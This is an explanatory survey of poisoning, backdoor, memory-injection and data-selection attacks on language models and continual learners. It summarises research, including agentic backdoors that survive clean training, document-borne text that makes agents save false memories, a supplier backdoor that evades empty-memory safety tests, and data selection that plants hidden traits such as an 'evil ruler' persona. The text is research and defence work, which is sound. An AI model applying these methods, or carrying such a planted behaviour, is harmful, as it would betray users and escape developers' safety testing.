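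When the team adapted P-Trojan to this setting, it survived fine-tuning much less well than in the original experiments. It succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 40% for an ordinary backdoor and 80% for the team's own method. These figures come from an earlier version of the experiment, in which some of the attacker's data overlapped with the developer's. P-Trojan's near-perfect persistence on film reviews may therefore not extend to longer and more varied tasks.

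Planting the ordinary backdoor in the 30-billion-weight model cut the share of test problems the model solved from 34% to 7%. A developer who ran a standard benchmark would surely notice the drop, which also makes this result less alarming.

More clean training helped only in some cases. The 7-billion-parameter model's ordinary backdoor still worked 17% of the time after 3,100 further updates on the same examples. When training started from nearly the same point but used new examples, the backdoor worked only 2% of the time after the same number of updates. The new examples came from failed attempts at fixing bugs, so being new wasn't the only difference, but repeating old data seems a poor way to remove a backdoor.

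### How many poisoned documents does it take?

An attacker who can't supply the whole model might still get some text into its training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the data. Researchers used to measure such attacks by that share, which suggested that larger models would be harder to attack because they train on more text.

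Researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, giving the largest over 20 times as much text as the smallest. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training text included 250 of these documents, but not when it included 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text.

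Similarly, in fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed to make a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present.

These results concern clean data that the model sees alongside the poison, but clean data that comes afterwards does weaken the backdoor. In one test, Souly and colleagues gave a model five batches of poison near the end of pretraining and then continued with clean text. The backdoor faded roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, quickly at first and then more slowly. When all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero.

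250 documents may be enough to plant a simple backdoor, but the backdoor may not survive years of updates. It is also unclear whether the attack would still work if the 250 documents were spread over ten updates. Within a single training run, it made little difference whether poisoned batches came at every step or every fifth step, as long as the total number of poisoned documents was the same. But real updates are much further apart than training steps, and the backdoor could fade between them.

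In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a backdoor survives later training. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then fine-tuned the model, trained it on human preferences and applied reinforcement learning, all with clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent run an attacker's command when the trigger appeared in its input. In one version, the trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear without further action by the attacker.

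A model with 4 billion weights ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of prompts with such a path. The rate was 52% for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 13% for one with 0.6 billion. The backdoor barely showed after pretraining because the model hadn't yet learned the format of an agent's conversations. It appeared once clean fine-tuning had taught the model that format, so testing straight after pretraining would have missed it.

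The poisoned documents that worked best stated the rule as if it were a technical fact. Documents that showed example conversations produced a rate of only 3% in the largest model.

Making the backdoor survive took far more poison than Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, poisoning 0.1% of the text, or about 500,000 documents, gave a final rate of 10.5% in the largest model. A single run with 2,500 poisoned documents gave 1.4%. The command was also harder to teach than gibberish, so the two counts aren't directly comparable.

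### When clean data makes poison work

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed that a small amount of poison that does nothing by itself can have an effect once a developer mixes it with clean data.

In the main experiment, a model told to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German, although earlier work had found that a model can pick up another's traits from such data if both start from the same weights.

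The team then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, without the instruction about German. The copy now answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, so the extra training didn't cause the change.

Clarke and colleagues propose that this happens because the poisoned data is ambiguous. Every example contains both a list of numbers and the name Michael, so the model could connect German with either. It favours the list, the more prominent feature, but everyday questions contain no lists. The clean examples contain lists without the name or any German, so the model learns to connect German with the name instead.

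They express this as a simple formula for L, the fraction of the trait that appears when someone uses the trigger in ordinary conversation:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are n_p and n_c, respectively. The variable q ranges from 0, if the clean data is unrelated to the poison, to 1, if it is the same kind of data without the trigger. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists connecting the trait with the task and with the trigger, respectively.

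The team chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples with q = 1 shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015, which raises L to 76%. If q = 0, L stays at 3% no matter how much clean data the developer adds.

The experiments showed the same dependence on similarity. When general instructions replaced the clean lists, the model produced no German at all. In a test with handwritten digits, the poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and labelled "7". When the patch was put on a 5, 6, 8 or 9, a small classifier answered "7" only 10% of the time. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 raised this to 61%, but adding the same number of clean images of the other digits lowered it to 6%.

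The effect can also produce harmful behaviour, though the increase was smaller. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed cheating on tasks, and each included an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. Clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction from 7% to 16%.

Clarke and colleagues mixed the clean and poisoned data in a single training run, so they didn't test whether a clean update can activate poison from an earlier one. In plain sequential training, the poisoned examples would be gone by the time the clean data arrived, but replay mixes the two. A poisoned batch could seem harmless when it arrives, enter the replay buffer, and take effect once similar clean data joins it. A team that tests each batch by training a trial model on it alone could miss the poison.

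The effect was tested only on the digit classifier and two small language models, and nearly all the language-model experiments trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The German backdoor needed at least about 500 poisoned examples, and with 50,000, one of the language models learned it without any clean data.

### Memory as a second form of continual learning

An agent's memory is usually a store of text outside the model. When the agent starts a task, the system searches the store and adds relevant entries to the model's input. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) lists four ways that entries get into the store. Someone may tell the agent to remember something, or the agent may save something under a general policy about what is worth keeping. The system may also summarise a long conversation to save space, or turn the agent's experience of a task into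 a procedure for next time.

Storing memories outside the model's weights is continual learning in the sense that past inputs change later behaviour. New entries don't overwrite old ones unless the system is designed that way, so a poisoned memory may not fade as a backdoor in the weights often does. However, the owner can read the entries and delete bad ones without retraining.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who can't access an agent's memory store directly but can put text in a document or web page that the agent will read. The text induces the agent to save a false memory about its user, such as a preference for a certain brand. To have an effect, the memory must be saved in the store, be retrieved in a later conversation and influence what the agent does.

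The first step of the attack, getting the model to save a false memory, worked up to 99.8% of the time on GPT-5.5, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of 200 false memories meant to change an agent's actions. Once a false memory came up in a later task, agents did what the attacker intended in 60 to 89% of tests, depending on the model. When a separate program managed the memory, the whole attack changed conversations as intended 41 to 74% of the time.

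In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) also found large differences between memory systems. They tested five on 155 long tasks that ran over several sessions, and all five were vulnerable. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker can plant harmful records without a malicious document, just by sending the agent queries.

An agent can also learn a harmful lesson from a real event. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) attacks a defence that writes new security rules after each attack. The attacker exposes the defence to a real attack, and the defence writes a rule that blocks that attack but also keeps the agent from doing legitimate work. The attacker never writes to the memory, so looking for inserted entries wouldn't reveal the problem.

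### A model that becomes unsafe as it remembers

*Asynchronous Agentic Poisoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that combines a backdoor in the model's weights with a trigger that builds up in the agent's memory. The attacker is the company that supplies the model, and it trains the model to hide markers in otherwise normal answers. The agent saves some of these answers as memories. When the markers later return in the model's input, they activate the backdoor.

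The model looked safe when tested without memories, with a rate of harmful behavior below 5%. After it accumulated memories, the rate rose to around 90%. The agent still improved with experience much as it should, so its performance gave little sign of a problem.

Because the model supplies its own trigger, the attacker needs no contact with it after release. A safety test that starts with an empty memory can't detect the attack, however many prompts it includes. Testers would first have to let the agent work and accumulate memories, and it isn't obvious for how long. Deleting the memories should make the agent safe again, but only until the model fills its memory with new markers.

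## How can choosing among genuine examples harm a model?

The attacks described so far all add something the attacker made, such as an altered image, a line of code or a false memory. In a selection attack, the attacker controls only which genuine examples the model trains on, how often and in what order. This control can stop a network from learning, and some experiments have used it to plant a backdoor or a hidden trait.

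### Why order and frequency matter

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and two training examples, with the losses

L₁(θ) = ½(θ − 1)² and L₂(θ) = ½(θ + 1)²

The first example pulls θ towards 1 and the second pulls it towards −1. Their average loss is lowest at 0, where θ starts. Each training step multiplies the gradient by a step size of 0.5 and subtracts the result from θ.

If the model starts with the first example, the gradient at 0 is −1, so θ moves to 0.5. The second example's gradient there is 1.5, so θ moves to 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. In the opposite order, θ moves to −0.5 and then to +0.25. The model trains once on each example either way, but it ends up closer to the target of the later example. Catastrophic forgetting is the same effect on a larger scale, with whole tasks in place of single examples.

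The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, works through the data in small random batches, and one full pass is called an epoch. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, use an expansion that separates the effect of order from everything else. For one epoch of N batches with step size η, it is

θ_end ≈ θ_start − η Σ_{j=1}^{N} g_j + η² Σ_{j=1}^{N} Σ_{k<j} H_j g_k

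where g_j is the gradient of the loss on batch j, and H_j is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. Both are measured at the starting weights. The first sum is the same in any order. The second depends on the order because it includes H_j g_k only if batch k comes before batch j. In the example above, both second derivatives are 1 and the gradients at 0 are −1 and 1, so this term is −0.25 or +0.25, which accounts for the whole result.

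Because η is squared, order matters much less when the steps are small. With a step size of 0.05, one pass would end 0.0025 away from 0. An attacker who imposed the same order on every pass would eventually move θ about ten times as far, to 0.026, because the small shifts accumulate. In normal training the order is random, so the shifts mostly cancel.

Changing how often each example appears has an effect that is harder to remove. If the attacker shows the first example three times as often as the second, the average loss is lowest at θ = 0.5 instead of θ = 0, and smaller steps don't remove that shift. If the second example never appears, θ goes to 1. An attacker who can repeat or leave out examples therefore has more control than one who can only rearrange them.

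### Sorting the training data

Shumailov and colleagues were the first to turn this into an attack on neural networks. Their attacker's code sits somewhere between the stored data and the network, for example in the operating system, the storage software or the program that draws random batches. The attacker doesn't need to see the network or know the data in advance:

1. During the first epoch, record the batches and pass them on unchanged.
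2. Train a small substitute network on the same batches.
3. From then on, use the substitute's loss to rank the data from easy to hard.
4. Deliver the data in a harmful order, such as easiest to hardest, or alternating between the two extremes.

Calculating the order-dependent term directly would take too much computation. The loss can stand in for it with less computation, because examples that the network gets badly wrong usually have large gradients.

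The attacker can apply the ranking in three ways. Reordering keeps each batch intact and changes only when it arrives. Reshuffling sorts the individual examples, which also changes the contents of the batches, but each example still appears once per epoch. With replacement, examples can repeat or never appear.

The table shows each network's test accuracy, in per cent, at the best point in its training. The ranges cover the four orders the team tried, all with batches of 32 examples.

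| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5 | 75.6 | 90.9 |
| Reordering | 78–80 | 51–54 | 90–92 |
| Reordering, with fresh batches every epoch | 89–90 | 72–75 | 90–91 |
| Reshuffling | 26–31 | 18–31 | 57–89 |

The last row understates the damage to the image networks. They did best in the first epoch, while the attacker was still recording the data, and then performed close to chance for almost all the remaining training.

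Reshuffling does so much harm because the training method depends on each batch being a random sample of the dataset. The gradient of a random batch equals, on average, the gradient for the whole dataset. Once the attacker has sorted the examples, one batch may contain only easy images and the next only hard ones, so no batch represents the whole dataset.

The evidence for reordering is weaker than the second row suggests. In those runs, the attacker kept reusing the batches from the first epoch, whereas training normally draws new ones each epoch. When the attacker reordered fresh batches, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by less than 2 points, so the repetition seems to have caused most of the 12-point drop. The network's accuracy on its *training* data was above 99%, compared with 96% in normal training, which suggests it had memorised the repeated batches. A team that watched only training accuracy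 would have thought the run was going unusually well. Reordering did no real harm to the news classifier, whether the batches were reused or fresh.

An attacker can do lasting harm by controlling a single epoch. In another test on CIFAR-10, the team attacked only the tenth epoch and trained normally before and after it. In the worst case, where each batch contained images of a single class, the effects lasted for more than 90 epochs. Sorting whole batches from low to high loss during that epoch left accuracy 3 points lower at epoch 100.

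These networks still had all their data when the attack ended. A continual learner that has discarded most of its old examples would have less data to recover with, so even a brief attack might do lasting harm. The replay sampler is the natural target in such a learner.

### Building a backdoor from natural images

Selection can also teach a network something specific. Li and Ditzler altered the pixels of new images so that their gradient matched that of mislabelled examples. Shumailov and colleagues matched gradients by selecting among unaltered training images.

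Their attacker first prepares a poisoned batch X̂, with a trigger on the images and the attacker's chosen label, but never gives it to the network. The attacker then searches the real dataset X for a batch X_i that has nearly the same effect:

minimise over X_i ⊂ X: ‖∇L(X̂; θ) − ∇L(X_i; θ)‖²

Genuine images can have the same effect on a model as poisoned ones because batches of very different images can have the same combined gradient. Suppose a network has two weights and the poisoned batch has a gradient of (2, 1). Two natural images with gradients of (3, −1) and (−1, 2) add up to the same gradient, though neither resembles the poison. If natural gradients vary in every direction, some combination will come close to almost any target, and a larger dataset offers more combinations.

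The team could not check every possible batch, because 50,000 images can form about 10¹¹⁵ batches of 32. Instead, they drew 300 batches at random and kept the closest. They also used ordinary data for up to 30% of each batch, so that the network kept learning its normal task.

The attack was tested on a network that had already trained on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs. With a flag-like pattern as the trigger, the success rate was 91% if the attacker had access to the network and 68% if the attacker used a substitute. Ordinary poisoning, with triggers and wrong labels in the data, reached over 99%. Most networks learned the backdoor after three to five of the chosen batches, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

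Those two success rates are the team's best across three batch sizes. When the attacker had access to the network, the rate dropped to 69% with batches of 128 images. The results also varied a lot depending on the class the attacker chose, with standard deviations of 13 and 19 points.

The other trigger, a set of white lines across the top of the image, largely failed. Its best success rate was 34% with access and 18% without, compared with about 10% expected from an unattacked network. Shumailov and colleagues found that their method mainly controls a network's output when it is making a mistake anyway, on images unlike its training data. The flag covers the whole image, so it probably causes such mistakes by itself. They report a single set of unattacked results for both triggers, so it is hard to tell how much of the flag's success comes from the chosen batches.

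Still, the experiment shows that natural, correctly labelled images can teach a network to respond to a pattern that none of them contains.

### A trait that no single example shows

Gradient matching takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to compare gradients repeatedly as the network changes. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method for language models, called logit-linear selection. It needs no gradients, and the attacker can choose all the data before training starts.

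Logit-linear selection grew out of experiments like the one with German and lists of numbers, in which a model that already had the trait wrote the training data. The method instead uses data that already exists.

A selection attack can start with an ordinary preference dataset of the kind developers use to make models more helpful. Each entry has a prompt p, a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. A common training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

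The attacker writes a system prompt s, an instruction placed ahead of a conversation, that describes the desired trait, such as "You really love owls." A scoring model then rates every entry:

score = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

Here P(r | p, s) is the probability that the scoring model assigns to response r with the instruction, and P(r | p) is the probability without it. The score therefore measures how much the instruction strengthens the scoring model's preference for r⁺. Suppose an entry is about removing a wine stain, and the model assigns the preferred answer four times the probability of the rejected one. If an instruction to love owls raises that ratio to six, the score is log 6 − log 4, or about 0.41, even though neither answer mentions an owl.

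The attacker keeps the highest-scoring entries and discards the rest. The victim trains on them without ever receiving the instruction.

### Why weak signals add up

The explanation relies on a pattern that some of the same researchers had found earlier. Imagine a huge table with a row for every possible instruction, a column for every prompt and response, and the log-probability of that response in each cell. In real language models, a fairly small set of numbers describes this table well:

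log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

where φ(s) and ψ(p, r) are lists of about 10,000 numbers each, one representing the instruction and the other the prompt and response. The approximation gets better as the lists get longer. This structure is absent from an untrained model and appears during pretraining.

If we write φ(∅) for the case with no instruction, the score becomes

score ≈ [φ(s) − φ(∅)] · [ψ(p, r⁺) − ψ(p, r⁻)]

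The first bracket is the direction the instruction pushes the model, and the second is roughly the direction training on that entry pushes it. A high score means the two directions partly agree.

The agreement is tiny for one entry, but it adds up over many. Suppose each selected entry pushes the model by 1 unit, with 0.02 units towards the trait and nearly all the rest in a random direction. Over 25,000 entries, the pushes towards the trait add up to 500 units, while the random pushes mostly cancel, leaving about √25,000, or 158. The total then points mainly towards the trait, although an inspector who read any one entry would see only the random part. Real data won't cancel this neatly, because preference data is meant to push a model in some directions, such as towards being helpful.

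Aden-Ali and colleagues also give a version of the score for ordinary fine-tuning data, which has one response per prompt. They expect it to work less well, because such data is less varied and its examples already push the model in a shared direction.

In a lecture on the work, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, Shetty (2026) also presents a formal result. If the approximation holds and the scoring model is close to the victim's starting point, training on the selected data shifts the victim's preferences in a way that correlates with the shift the instruction would have caused. The result guarantees the direction of the change but not its size, so an attacker can't use it to predict how strongly the trait will show.

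### Testing the method

The researchers scored a public preference dataset, Tulu 2.5, using a model with 7 billion weights, and kept the top tenth. They tried to give models three kinds of trait:

- For a fondness for a particular animal, they removed every entry that mentioned the animal.
- For answering in another language, they kept only entries in English.
- For the persona of an evil ruler, the instruction told the scoring model to work towards subordinating humanity.

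Models trained on the selected data showed the traits without being instructed to. In one of Shetty's examples, a model asked about personal budgeting warned of an "elephant in the bushes", meaning a large unexpected bill.

The tests with animals and languages are the best evidence that the trait was not visible in individual examples, because a simple search can confirm that no references to elephants and no Spanish sentences remain. Hints of an evil persona are much harder to rule out.

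The selected data also worked on models from different families, whereas the lists of numbers work best when both models start from the same weights. Syla and Li (2026), in notes on Shetty's lecture, explain the difference by assuming that ψ, the representation of a prompt and response, is much the same in all language models. If so, data that pushes one model towards a trait should push others towards it too.

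In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) replicated the transfer between models. A scoring model with only 1 billion weights chose 25,000 of 740,000 entries to encourage either flattery or misalignment. The team then trained that model and four unrelated ones, with up to 8 billion weights, on the chosen entries. The trait became stronger in the trained models than in the originals or in models trained on 25,000 randomly chosen entries.

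To measure flattery, they asked 500 factual questions and had the user suggest an answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong. A model that flatters its users does much better when the suggestion is right than when it is wrong. Preference training of any kind might make a model more agreeable, so the comparison with random selection matters.

The entries weren't completely untouched, since the team cut every response to its first 20 tokens. They did the same to the random entries, so the cut doesn't explain the difference. (They also developed a way to recover the hidden trait from the selected data.)

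An attacker could publish a "filtered" version of a well-known dataset, using only a small model to choose which examples to keep. The attacker would not need to know which models people will train on the data, and every entry would match one in the original dataset.

### When the hidden trait fails to appear

The same selected data can have a strong effect under one training setup and almost none under another. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tested this with a model of 1 billion weights and an instruction to love owls. Among other settings, they varied β, which controls how closely DPO holds the model to its original behaviour. When trained on 15,000 selected entries from one public dataset with β at 0.02, the model barely acquired the trait. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 made the trait stronger in every version they trained.

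The trait was stronger at higher β, even though a higher β restrains the model more. Where the trait appeared, it was also stronger when Feng and colleagues trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, which is another way to limit change. They suggest that such limits favour simple changes, and that a general liking for owls is a simpler change than thousands of separate adjustments to individual answers.

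Developers use both kinds of limit to keep a model from losing its earlier abilities. Backdoors also tend to last longer in systems that limit change, so a continual learner may face the same problem with hidden traits. But the study didn't test continual learning methods such as EWC, and the attack would have to work under whatever settings the developer chose.

Complicated behaviours are probably harder to plant than simple preferences. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built sets of about 150 examples each, using the version of the score for ordinary fine-tuning data. They found that this method, and a related one in which a model writes the data, worked better for preferences than for open-ended behaviours. The small size of the sets may be part of the reason, since 150 entries in the calculation above would push the model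 3 units towards the trait and about 12 units in random directions.

All these studies measured the trait soon after training on the selected data, so they don't show whether it would survive further updates, which an attack on a continual learner might require.

### Poison that gets itself selected

Some systems choose their own training examples, and an attacker can exploit their selection rule without changing it. In active learning, a model selects unlabelled examples for people to label, usually those for which its predictions are least certain, because labelling everything would cost too much. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed poisoned images to make the model's predictions as uncertain as possible.

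This is a hybrid of data poisoning and a selection attack. The selection rule works as intended and people label the images correctly, but the images contain a trigger. A content check could therefore find them in principle.

A common measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H(x) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

where p_k is the probability that the model gives to class k. If a model is split evenly between two classes, the entropy is 0.69. If it is 99% sure of one of them, the entropy is 0.06. Adding a trigger can make the model more confident about an image, in which case the system is less likely to choose it.

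The attacker can read the current model and alter some of the new images before the system chooses among them. For each image, the attacker makes 100 variants with different noise, blur or brightness, adds the trigger to each, and keeps the one with the highest entropy. The attacker repeats this for up to 15 rounds, starting each new round from the last variant kept, with its trigger removed.

In the experiments on CIFAR-10, the attacker poisoned 0.5% of the new images. In each of ten rounds, the system chose 1% of all the new images for labelling, then continued training from its previous weights. The selection rate is the share of the poisoned images that the system has chosen so far.

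With one faint trigger, the system's first selection included 5.8% of the poisoned images when the attacker only added the trigger, and 80.8% after 15 rounds of optimisation. Random selection would include about 1%. After optimisation, poisoned images made up about 40% of the first batch that people labelled, although they were only 0.5% of the images available.

Nearly all of the gain came in that first selection, and the rate had risen only to 81.0% by the tenth. With random selection, the rate was between 7 and 12% by then, about what would be expected from choosing a tenth of the images. The attacker had optimised the images against the model as it was at the start, and the model may no longer have been uncertain about them once it changed.

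Although the images were selected, that trigger mostly failed to create a strong backdoor. A faint pattern of waves over the whole image worked better. The table shows the wave trigger's results in per cent, before and after the 15 rounds of optimisation. The margin rule chooses images for which the model's two most likely classes have the closest probabilities, and the least-confidence rule chooses those whose most likely class has the lowest probability.

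| Selection rule | Poisoned images chosen in the first selection | Final attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.6 → 0.8 | 14.6 → 16.4 |
| Entropy | 23.8 → 89.4 | 29.7 → 43.7 |
| Margin | 4.6 → 32.4 | 21.0 → 30.0 |
| Least confidence | 23.8 → 95.8 | 27.1 → 48.2 |

When Zhi and colleagues forced the system to choose every poisoned image at the start, the attack's success rate was 46.0%. Optimisation had therefore made the attack about as successful as it could be with these images under two of the selection rules, and the strength of the trigger became the limit. Accuracy on clean images did not drop noticeably.

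The attack depends heavily on access to the exact model. When the attacker optimised the images on a network with a different design, or even one with the same design but different random starting weights, the system chose them about as often as by chance. Two equally accurate networks can give uncertain predictions for different images. An attacker without the current weights would need another way to predict which images the system will choose.

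## What can an attacker do by controlling replay?

A replay buffer persists across updates and supplies examples at every step, so an attacker who changes its contents or how the system samples from it can influence all later training.

The buffer may also be separate from the training code. *Reverb* (Cassirer, Barth-Maron et al., 2021) describes a replay store that DeepMind and Google built for reinforcement learning. It runs as a network service with its own sampler, and client programs can change the priority of each stored item. For speed, the sampler selects items without using their content. *Efficient Data-Parallel Continual Learning with Asynchronous Distributed Rehearsal Buffers* (Bouvier, Nicolae et al., 2024) spreads a continual learning buffer over as many as 128 processors. At each step, every processor adds examples drawn at random from the whole collection, including those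 stored on other machines. In systems like these, an attacker who took over the sampling could change what the network rehearses without altering the rest of the training code.

### Relabelling the stored examples

The most direct attack is to corrupt the buffer's contents. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a system that detects network intrusions. The system classifies records of network traffic as normal or as one of seven kinds of attack, and it learned these eight classes over four tasks, two classes per task. Its buffer kept a fixed percentage of each class's training records.

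The attacker could edit the stored records but had no access to the network's weights. After each task, the attacker gave every stored record a wrong label, chosen at random from the other classes in the buffer. With 1% of each class's records in the buffer, final accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53%. Buffers of 5% and 10% gave almost the same result.

The 1% figure understates the attack. It is the share of records that the system stored, and all of those had wrong labels. By the last task, the buffer held about 6,800 old records and the task itself had only about 3,500 new ones, so roughly two-thirds of the examples in that round of training were mislabelled. Ariffin and colleagues didn't test flipping only some of the labels.

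The network probably learned its newest task well and mislabelled the old ones, as replay from the buffer had trained it to do. The last task's two classes make up 0.52% of the test records, so a network could reach 0.53% accuracy by getting those right and nearly everything else wrong. A second score, which counts all eight classes equally, was 0.21, close to the 0.25 that two perfect classes would give. The paper suggests instead that the network put almost everything in one class, but that would make the second score close to zero. With no replay at all, accuracy was also 0.52%.

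Ariffin and colleagues point out that any team tracking accuracy would notice this attack. They also tested one that is harder to notice. They changed the timing information in some stored records and labelled them as normal traffic, to make the detector ignore intrusions sent with that timing. Overall accuracy stayed above 97%, although the score that counts all classes equally fell from 0.996 to 0.893 with the largest buffer.

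Six of the nine estimates of the backdoor's success rate were between 95 and 100%, but the other three were between 150 and 220%, which is impossible. The paper attributes the error partly to test data that still contained triggers from earlier rounds. All the main results come from one dataset and one random seed.

Both attacks leave evidence in the buffer. Wrong labels also get into buffers by accident, and in *EARL*, Millunzi, Bonicelli and colleagues look for them by periodically pausing replay and measuring the loss on the stored examples. The loss rises faster for mislabelled examples because the network forgets them sooner. This method probably requires most of the labels to be right, so it might not work on a buffer where all of them are wrong.

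### When correct examples increase forgetting

Replay can do harm even if every stored example is correct. In *Replay can provably increase forgetting*, Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2026) proved this for linear regression, where the model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs. They found tasks for which replaying randomly chosen old examples increases forgetting on average, and showed that replaying more examples doesn't always help.

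Suppose, for example, that a model has three weights, all starting at 0. It has learned two old examples, with inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and answer 0 for both. It must now learn a new example with input (3, 1, 1) and answer 1. Gradient descent ends at the weights closest to its starting point that fit all the examples it trains on.

| Old examples replayed | Final weights | Squared error on the two old examples |
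|---|---|---|
| None | (0.27, 0.09, 0.09) | 0.08 |
| The first | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| The second | (0.3, 0, 0.1) | 0.09 |
| Both | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

Replaying the first old example holds the first weight at 0. That weight had the most influence on the new answer, so the other two have to change much more, and the model does worse on the second old example. Replaying both old examples prevents this. If the model can replay only one, an attacker who picks the first does nearly three times as much damage as one who picks the second.

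Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also found harmful replay in a neural network. On a common benchmark, the results depended heavily on which examples they replayed.

### Amnesia: changing only the selection

In Amnesia, an attack by Sharshar and colleagues, an insider controls the replay sampler but doesn't change the buffer. The attacker can read the stored examples' labels and logged losses, which may be out of date, but can't see the network's weights, its gradients or the new data. The number of examples replayed at each step is fixed, so replaying some classes more means replaying others less. The attack uses the logged losses to estimate which replay choices will do the most harm.

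Learners without a replay buffer aren't exposed to Amnesia. Sharshar and colleagues suggest that similar attacks might work on any system that selects past information, such as a language model that retrieves memories, but they didn't test this.

They tested the attack on four image datasets, each split into five or ten tasks. The network was a ResNet-18 with a buffer of 500 images, and it replayed 50 of them at each step. The team attacked four replay methods:

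- ER is ordinary replay.
- ER-ACE changes the loss so that new classes disturb the network's representation of old ones less.
- DER++ also replays the outputs that the network originally gave for the stored images.
- SCR trains the network to represent images of the same class in similar ways.

The table shows final accuracy in per cent, without and with the attack, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | ER | ER-ACE | DER++ | SCR |
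|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.4 → 29.3 | 65.2 → 34.2 | 64.0 → 33.1 | 59.6 → 31.1 |
| CORe50 | 55.4 → 32.5 | 68.7 → 36.0 | 61.7 → 30.1 | 52.9 → 28.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.2 → 20.3 | 44.2 → 23.3 | 33.1 → 18.7 | 33.5 → 21.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 17.0 → 8.2 | 23.5 → 13.1 | 21.8 → 10.2 | 22.5 → 11.4 |

In all 16 cases, the network lost between 36% and 53% of its accuracy. Two other network designs, tested with ER-ACE on CIFAR-100, lost nearly half of their accuracy. The attack mostly passed checks on the amount of replay and the class mix.

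The damage was nearly all forgetting. With ER-ACE on CIFAR-10, the average drop on earlier tasks rose from 15.2 to 56.9 percentage points. From this we can work out how well the network did on each task just after learning it. If T is the number of tasks, the definitions of average accuracy and backward transfer give

average accuracy just after learning = final accuracy + ((T − 1)/T) × forgetting

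For ER-ACE, this is about 77% without the attack (65.2 + 0.8 × 15.2) and about 80% with it (34.2 + 0.8 × 56.9), so a team that tested only the newest task would not have noticed a problem.

The same calculation gives impossible values for CORe50. For ER, it gives 32.5 + 0.9 × 84.4, or 108%, under attack and 103% without the attack. Either some of the published figures for that dataset are wrong, or the team calculated them differently from the definitions in the paper. The other three datasets don't have this problem.

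### Comparison with poisoning

Sharshar and colleagues also compared Amnesia with three poisoning attacks, using ordinary replay on CIFAR-10. The last column of the table applies the formula above to their results. All figures are percentages, except forgetting, which is in percentage points.

| Attack | Final accuracy | Forgetting | Accuracy just after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 55.1 | 94 |
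| Li and Ditzler's targeted attack | 19.6 | 66.3 | 73 |
| PACOL | 15.8 | 68.7 | 71 |
| BrainWash | 25.5 | 75.4 | 86 |
| Amnesia | 29.3 | 82.7 | 95 |

The poisoning attacks lowered final accuracy further, but Amnesia caused more forgetting. The poisoned networks did worse on each task from the start (last column), so they had less to forget. Under Amnesia, the network learned each task normally and then forgot it.

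This comparison is only a rough guide. The paper gives few details of how the team ran the poisoning attacks, and PACOL did the most damage here even though its designers found that it barely worked on photographs. The paper also probably mislabels the test as task-incremental, because guessing would score 50% in that setting, far more than any of the attacked networks scored.

### What caused the damage?

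An unbalanced class mix can do this much harm even without an attacker. *Beyond Class Marginals* (2026) compared ways of choosing replayed examples for ER-ACE, using a buffer of 5,120 images and replaying 32 at each step. One rule favours the stored examples that new learning would interfere with most. It scored 16 percentage points below random selection on CIFAR-100, roughly halving accuracy, and 8 points below on Tiny ImageNet. The rule drew on an average of only 7.4 classes per step, compared with 21.7 for random selection. Two rules that spread replay evenly over the classes beat random selection by 2 to 3 points.

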